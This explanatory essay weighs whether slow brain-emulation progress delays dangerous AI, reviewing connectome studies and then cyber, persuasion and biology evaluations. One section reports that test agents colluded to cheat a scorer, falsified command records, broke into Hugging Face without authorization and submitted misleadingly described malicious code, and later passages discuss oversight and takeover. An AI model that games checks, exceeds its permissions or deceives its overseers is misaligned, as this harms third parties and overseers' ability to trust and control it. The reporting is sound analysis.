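*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, and its common hermaphrodite form has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. They had spent 15 years on it, tracing cells with coloured pens on printed microscope images. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where electric current passes directly from one cell to the next. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts about ten more worm connectomes since then.

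Forty years after the first map, no simulation does everything a worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a virtual worm that crawls, but its simulated neurons control the body without receiving signals back. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds that feedback and moves towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. It includes only 136 neurons, and its developers checked just five of them against electrical recordings from real cells. Real worms also learn which smells go with food, search systematically when food disappears, and sleep. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that neurons use as signals, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation accounts for them.

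As with the lobster's stomach circuit, the worm's wiring diagram has not led to a full explanation. A 2023 experiment by Randi and colleagues suggests one reason. They activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often spread differently from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age. Many of these differences may not matter, but nobody yet knows which ones do.

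Another approach is to predict the worm's neural activity without modelling its cells. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. They estimated that predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Part of the delay has practical causes. Researchers could not control chosen worm neurons with light until 2005, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The worm is therefore good evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough to make a working copy, but weaker evidence of how long a large, well-funded team would take to make one.

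### The fruit fly and its virtual copies

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through microscope images of very thin slices, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model the same year, using few assumptions. The model's neurons all have identical properties. Each one adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. To set the strength of a connection, the researchers counted its synapses, made the number positive if the connection excites or negative if it inhibits, and multiplied it by a single constant that they found by trial and error. When they activated the model's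 sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons for feeding. The model also reproduced part of the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae.

Researchers can learn a great deal about simple responses from a good wiring diagram, but this may work unusually well in flies. Mineault points out that brains differ little from one fly to another and that wiring determines most of what their circuits do, whereas more depends on learning in the cortex of mammals.

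In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. Its co-founder called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", as quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team joined Shiu's model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and an existing virtual body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but the virtual one uses only a handful. These send general instructions, such as to turn or speed up, to separate programs that learned to move the legs by imitating real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron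 affects the movement. What the virtual fly sees has little effect on what it does, and it cannot learn or get hungry. Eon Systems says the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

Researchers at the University of Washington soon showed that a realistic walk proves little. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's connectome to the virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The worm has no legs, but the combination walked very much like a fly because the trained network was producing the walk. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist quoted in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, suspects that a random network would have done as well as Eon's fly brain. Shiu, who now works at Eon, conceded in the same article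 that the company's fly is not a full copy.

*The digital sphinx* has weaknesses too. It did not test a random network in place of the worm's, as a peer reviewer of the preprint complained. Another reviewer noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's circuits may have supplied a rhythm that was useful for walking. The sphinx also differs from Eon's system, in which the company says it set the links between brain and body by hand. But the warning still applies to any model in which a trained part sits between the connectome and the behaviour.

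That September, Google and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. The map includes the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, so modellers can now follow commands much further towards the muscles. Within days, videos appeared online that supposedly showed the fly's connectome playing the video game Beat Saber. Mineault, who looked into the demonstrations, states flatly that nobody has uploaded a fly. He reports that the Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on one song and made little use of what it saw.

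### From a grain of mouse brain to the Human Brain Project

The MICrONS project published the largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue in 2025. It covers a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, but no one has published a connectome of a whole mouse brain to base this on.

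For the human brain, the largest comparable map also covers about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Simulations can be far larger than the maps if their builders guess the wiring. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* explains that the team inferred the connections from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The program took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of activity. It shows that computers can handle that many neurons, but it is not a copy of anyone's brain.

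The Human Brain Project was the most expensive attempt to simulate a human brain. The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that it was possible to build one within ten years, and in 2013 the European Union chose his proposal as one of two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of more than €1 billion. The project was meant to combine what neuroscientists knew in one computer model, which would help to explain brain diseases and inspire new kinds of computer. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow approach. New leaders moved the emphasis from a single simulation to shared tools and data.

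The project ended in 2023 after costing about €600 million. It left a detailed atlas of the human brain, a research platform called EBRAINS, computers with brain-inspired chips, and models of individual patients' brains that doctors have tested as an aid to epilepsy surgery. It did not produce the simulation of a human brain that Markram had promised. That is a reason to doubt confident timetables for copying a brain, but it is a poor test of whether funding can produce an emulation, because the project stopped trying to build one.

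### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect and by how many synapses. It does not directly give the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal arrives or the way each cell responds to its inputs. Electron microscopes, which researchers have used for nearly all such maps, reveal little about the molecules that determine these properties. Some maps also miss many gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically. Hormones and other chemicals can change how a whole circuit behaves without altering its connections, and a map made from a dead brain cannot show how connections change as the animal learns.

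Recordings from living brains could supply some of what is missing, but they lag behind brain maps. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which researchers had individually recorded more than 90% of the neurons at the same time. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish, about half of the worm's neurons and roughly 1% of a mouse's. Scientists can spend years mapping a dead brain, but a living brain is opaque, moves and is damaged by the equipment. Researchers therefore hope to use small animals to learn rules for inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and then apply those rules to mammals, though nobody has yet shown that the rules work there.

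### A microprocessor as a test case

Even with all the missing data, researchers might not understand the brain, and they would have trouble telling whether their explanation was right. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that people already understand, the MOS 6502 chip. The Apple I computer used this chip, and an Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, connect. A simulation based on this map runs the original Atari games.

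Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and they treated the three games as three kinds of behaviour. An engineering student can explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. Using neuroscience methods, Jonas and Kording found many patterns but did not recover this explanation.

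| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the wiring | Several apparent types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Removing transistors one at a time | Some that only one game needed | They do general jobs such as addition |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors that seemed tuned to brightness | The examples had no direct role in setting it |
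| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Some real influences, such as registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | The chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | How it carries out instructions |

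The removal experiment is the easiest to misread. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. The remaining 385 mattered for only some of the games, so an incautious researcher might have concluded that one of them was specifically responsible for Donkey Kong.

The test put the methods at one disadvantage, because the chip only started games and never did a single simple task that might have isolated its adding circuit. Brains also differ greatly from chips, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely. But most of the differences they list made the chip easier to study, because it is small and predictable and they could record or remove any part of it. Their result is a good reason to doubt that larger datasets will let us understand the brain without better theories. *The tale of the neuroscientists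 and the computer*, a parable in which a researcher studies computers damaged by hammer blows, similarly criticises neuroscience for repeatedly finding effects without a strong theory of how they arise.

This supports the premise that understanding is far off, at least at Marr's level of procedures. But the same experiment is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy a brain, because the enthusiasts' copy of the chip worked perfectly even though the analysis of it explained little. They needed only the wiring and the simple, well-known rule for how a transistor responds to its inputs.

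### Copying without a theory

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom hoped that something similar would work for people. Their 2008 roadmap describes whole brain emulation in three stages. A machine scans a preserved brain in fine detail, software converts the images into a model of every relevant cell and connection, and a computer runs the model with a real or simulated body. They argued that engineers would need a lot of low-level data and the rules for how each part changes over time, but no theory of what the circuits are for.

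Zanichelli and colleagues follow the roadmap in distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out. An emulation would have the writer's memory of the event, or would lack it for the same reason the writer does.

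Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can emulate a brain without knowing how it works. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he contrasts two approaches. One, which he associates with Robin Hanson and the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), is to measure the brain's parts and assemble them into an emulation. The other is to work out the brain's algorithms first, then use a scan to fill in one person's details. Byrnes expects any uploads to come from the second approach. This fits his view that neurons are messy, since it is hard to tell which of a neuron's minor effects to include without knowing what its circuit is for.

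Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who has promoted brain emulation for decades, is much more committed to the goal, but he also expects that people will need to understand a good deal about the brain before they can achieve it. Real scans contain gaps and errors, which would carry over into the emulation. With the chip, the enthusiasts could see at once whether a game ran. An emulated brain with small errors might produce only meaningless activity, and its builders would have to know roughly what each region should be doing to find the fault.

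Dalrymple, who had worked on a project to emulate the worm, is more optimistic, so Byrnes warns against concluding from the worm's history alone that human uploads must be far away. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses Dalrymple's plan and identifies labelling the proteins in the cell membrane as the step most likely to fail. These proteins help determine how a neuron responds, and there may be too many kinds for the available dyes to distinguish. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* suggests that a simpler copy, with only the electrical structure and no ability to learn, might be fairly easy to make and still be useful. But without learning, it would not match people across most cognitive tasks.

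Copying a brain therefore avoids less of the work of understanding it than it seems to, though neither route needs the full understanding required under the strict claim. On Byrnes's route, engineers would know the brain's main algorithms before they had an emulation, and could use them to build an AI that was not a copy of any person's brain.

### When neuroscientists expect an emulation

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists about memory and emulation. The median respondent expected a successful emulation of the worm *C. elegans* around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125. A worm emulation in 2045 would come 59 years after researchers published the worm's wiring diagram.

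The respondents disagreed about what a copy would have to contain. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. Yet a majority thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require at least some information about the types and locations of individual molecules. Their median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain would hold enough information to decode some long-term memories was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Their median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain's structure could in theory yield a working emulation was also about 40%.

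Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues paid participants, but the response rate was only 12% among specialists in the physical basis of memory and 7% among people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Those who find emulation plausible may have been more willing to answer. Kendziorra belongs to a foundation that has an interest in the subject because it works on preserving people after death. The dates are still the best available summary of what neuroscientists think. They support the premise that copying a human brain is a distant prospect, but they are not evidence about whether AI has to wait for it.

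### AI as a tool for neuroscience

A forecast for 2125 also depends on how much AI will help. So far it has helped most clearly with mapping. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, adjusted for inflation, reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Part of the fall came from faster microscopes, and much of the rest came from software that traces neurons through the images.

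Estimates for mapping a mouse brain have fallen even faster. In 2023 a report from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that the work would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Asimov Press now suggests it could be done in five years for about $100 million. It credits Google's tracing program PATHFINDER, a method of swelling brain tissue so that its details show up under light microscopes, and another method that gives each neuron its own colour code. The new figure is also a forecast, since nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at that price.

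AI has done less for the harder parts of the problem. Better tracing software does not let researchers record from every neuron in a living mouse or provide the theory that was missing in the microprocessor experiment. Artificial networks can predict the worm's neural activity but do not explain it, just as the vision networks did not explain the visual cortex. More capable AI systems might propose theories and design experiments to test them, which could speed up understanding as well.

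Forecasts of slow progress in neuroscience are therefore weak evidence that AI will progress slowly, because neuroscience may stay slow only if AI stalls for some other reason. Anyone who argues that the pace of neuroscience limits the pace of AI would have to say how much AI can speed up brain research before it needs the results.

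## Whether dangerous AI needs human-like intelligence

The sceptics' first premise is that nothing short of AGI is dangerous. Slow progress in neuroscience would delay dangerous AI only if that premise is true. Today's language models are a good test of both the premise and the strict claim, because engineers built them without a theory of the brain.

The answer depends largely on how much harm counts as dangerous. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* thought that a machine without a body could only "steal people's money, crash Netflix", so it would be less dangerous than a person with a gun. This is an argument against AI causing extinction, but the interviewee still accepts that AI could cause theft and disruption, which can do serious harm if the target is a hospital.

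### Three grades of danger

At the lowest grade of danger, a person wants to cause harm and the AI makes it easier or cheaper. Researchers can test for this by comparing how people do on the same task with and without the AI, or by telling the AI to do the task itself.

Harmful action without authorization is a grade higher, because the AI does damage that nobody asked for. To rule out a user who wanted the damage, investigators need a record of the system's instructions as well as its actions.

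The most severe danger is a threat to human survival, which nobody can test directly. Evidence for it would have to show that a system could keep operating despite attempts to stop it, obtain the means to kill people everywhere, and use them against governments that fought back.

The grades are only a rough scale of damage. A terrorist with an AI's help might kill many people, while an AI that breaks into a computer on its own might do little harm.

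### Attacks on computer networks

Some of the best evidence that AI can help a harmful user comes from cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far a model gets when told to attack a simulated company. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

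Mythos Preview got stuck in a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, a newer version of the model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI had told the models to attack and given them access to the networks. The simulated companies had no staff or software defending them, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside.

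Epoch AI reports that sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests but did not lead to a catastrophe when it was released. That is a good reason not to treat test results as forecasts of disaster. But a catastrophe also requires an attacker who gets past the developer's safeguards and finds a vulnerable target, so the lack of one after a release is weak evidence of what the model can do.

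In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the company's own safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In tests led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a browser and an operating system that engineers had strengthened against attack, and turned them into working attacks. This partly answers the objection that AISI's networks had no defences, though attacking a strengthened browser is different from attacking a company whose staff notice intruders and respond.

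OpenAI made this judgement about its own product, and some of its published results come from a version with fewer restrictions than the one most customers get. Testing with reduced safeguards is a sensible way to learn what a model can do, but it exaggerates what an ordinary user can get from it. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

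Some tests have become too easy to measure the best models. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test cannot measure how long a task must be before the model begins to fail.

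METR, a non-profit that makes similar estimates for software work, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The longest time horizons are therefore poor evidence that an AI could carry out a plan lasting months, which a threat to human survival might require.

### Persuasion and laboratory work

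A swindler or propagandist might want an AI that is good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000.

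The debaters changed opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI models changed them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

The models apparently won because of how much information they could supply, which is one of the ways they differ most from a human speaker. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

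Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The results show that AI can beat skilled people at persuasion, a skill a harmful user would value. But the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about policy or charity, so the results do not show how well an AI could persuade someone to hand over their savings.

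The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them had access to the internet, and half also had access to leading language models. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

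Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The developers' safety filters were off, so they do not explain the poor result. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A demonstration may teach practical skills, such as growing cells, better than text does.

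However, Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Because far fewer did, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also did somewhat better at growing cells and got further through most of the individual steps. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made people worse, to 2.62.

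The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into capable virologists. It is weaker evidence about newer models or about experts, who can recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. These agents ran on OpenAI models, mainly an unreleased research model. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with reduced safeguards and had meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" and acknowledges that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions.

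Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI did not pay them. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used a shared message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack.

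Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, but the later investigation found that they had already worked out how to get the right answer to any of the tasks by cheating. Their written reasoning showed that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained this way. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

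OpenAI attributes this partly to training, which can reward cheating that the developers fail to notice. One training run that contributed to the research model reinforced attempts to find hidden files and probe network settings, and these attempts became more frequent during the run. The test also contained many tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, 198 out of 898. Agents rarely gave up on these tasks, which made up 93% of those they discussed on the message board during the attack.

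None of this required hatred or a wish for power. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". One agent wrote that the attack was arguably unauthorized, then went back to solving its task. The breach is therefore strong evidence that a system can take harmful, unauthorized action without a human-like motive for harm.

The damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data and gained extensive control over parts of Hugging Face's systems and an OpenAI research cluster, but OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. It also believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. The independent investigators did not assess those safeguards and looked almost entirely at events between 7 and 13 July.

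OpenAI later built a simulation from the test's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the simulation around a failure it already knew about, so Astra might still exceed its permissions in an unfamiliar situation.

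### Two predictions from 2022

Trötzmüller's interviews include two predictions that later events can help test. Neither appeared under the neuroscience heading, so the neuroscience argument could still be right even if both fail. But they show how well some sceptics judged the limits of trained systems.

The prediction that an AI would never learn to deceive people appeared under the heading "AGI development is limited by training". The speaker argued that an AI needs millions of attempts to learn a skill, and that nobody could build a virtual training ground for deception without simulating human minds. This overlooked how much a model can learn about influencing people from text that people have written. The models in Hackenburg's experiments did not need simulated minds to practise on.

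Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion, which need not involve deceit, and they instructed the models in the policy conversations to provide information. But some of the models' claims were false, and participants were bad at noticing. Their impression that a partner had lied was almost uncorrelated with the share of that partner's claims that were false (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

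The Hugging Face agents provide more direct evidence. In more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had deliberately made the record show a false result for a command. The agents were testing a way to fool the automatic scorer, and these attempts were easy to notice. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but one submitted malicious code with a misleading description. The speaker was wrong to say that AI would not be able to deceive, though a few crude cases do not show that it can deceive careful investigators for long.

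The other prediction was listed under "missing ingredient". An interviewee said that a computer would never make its own reasonable forecast about a complex question, such as when AGI will arrive, and might only repeat what some expert had written online. The AGI question is a poor test because nobody knows the answer and experts disagree by decades.

A fairer test uses questions whose answers will soon be known. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues described a system based on language models that searched for news articles and estimated the probability of real events. Its accuracy came close to that of the combined forecasts on competitive forecasting sites, but did not match it overall. This is evidence against the claim that such systems can never forecast well, but it does not show that the system could make a good forecast about AGI, where there are few comparable past events to learn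 from.

### What a threat to human survival would take

No test or incident so far has shown that an AI system could cause human extinction. AISI's simulated companies did not defend themselves, and the beginners in Hong's trial gained little from AI in a real laboratory. OpenAI began stopping the Hugging Face agents' test runs once it noticed them. Fooling a scorer is also a very different goal from causing human extinction.

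Several interviewees gave reasons to think that no AI could carry out a plan to kill everyone. One said that a system with such a plan would be "operating under strict scrutiny" and would meet extreme resistance if anyone suspected it. The breach shows that scrutiny can be slow. The agents' first message board dates from 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity later that month. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance, and OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Still, people did find out, and a plan to kill everyone would probably leave many more traces.

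Another interviewee argued that human power comes from millions of people working together, so a single machine could never defeat humanity. However, an AI's operators can run many copies of it, so it does not have to act alone. The Hugging Face agents divided up the work and passed on discoveries. They also got in one another's way and adopted other agents' goals too readily, so they fell far short of a human organisation.

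The sceptics' first premise is most plausible for an AI that sets out to defeat humanity unaided. Such a system would need to plan for months, obtain resources, deal with people and adapt when they fought back. A system that could do all this would be close to AGI.

But people might supply the abilities that a system lacks. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible could use a specialised program to design a disease, and the program would not need to plan or persuade. Trötzmüller's screening question excluded such cases, which makes the premise look stronger than it is. People might also give a limited system control over something dangerous. One sceptic saw a danger if people gave an untested AI a vague goal and direct control of many important systems, but thought this highly unlikely. In that case the danger would depend as much on what people had connected to the AI as on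 its intelligence. Nobody has shown that either route could cause extinction rather than a catastrophe that many people would survive.

### Harmful but not generally intelligent

The sceptic's best reply is that these systems can do harm but are not generally intelligent. OpenAI welcomed users to the "AGI era" when it released Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Within days, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, disputed that Astra was AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). Yann LeCun, a co-author of the 2022 NeuroAI paper, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026).

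They may be right. A model can find flaws in a browser and still be unable to run a business for years or learn a new trade as a person does. Neither the cybersecurity tests nor the persuasion experiments measured general intelligence.

This reply protects the second premise, that nobody can build AGI without understanding the brain. If Astra were AGI, it would be a counterexample, because its developers had no such understanding. But anyone who gives this reply concedes that systems without general intelligence can help attackers and break into a company's servers unasked, so they must give up the first premise as it applies to serious harm. The strict claim also fails if "dangerous" includes serious harm, though a sceptic can still hold both premises about extinction.

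The argument might still show that it is too early to work on preventing an AI from wiping out humanity on its own, but not that AI safety in general can wait. The two kinds of work also overlap. After the breach, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its agents, monitored their reasoning more closely and put more effort into training models to stay within their permissions. Developers need such measures for today's systems and would need them even more for a system that threatened human survival. People can also doubt AGI and still share this concern. In his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus called for regulation of systems he did not consider generally intelligent, partly because of disinformation and cybercrime.

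A sceptic could try to defend the first premise by defining AGI as any AI able to threaten humanity. The premise would then be true by definition, but the second premise would become the claim that nobody can build such an AI without understanding the brain. That claim is nearly the argument's conclusion, and the difficulty of reproducing human thought would no longer be enough to support it. The sceptic would also have to show that speed, large numbers of copies and skill at hacking could not together make a machine able to threaten humanity if it thought quite differently from a person.
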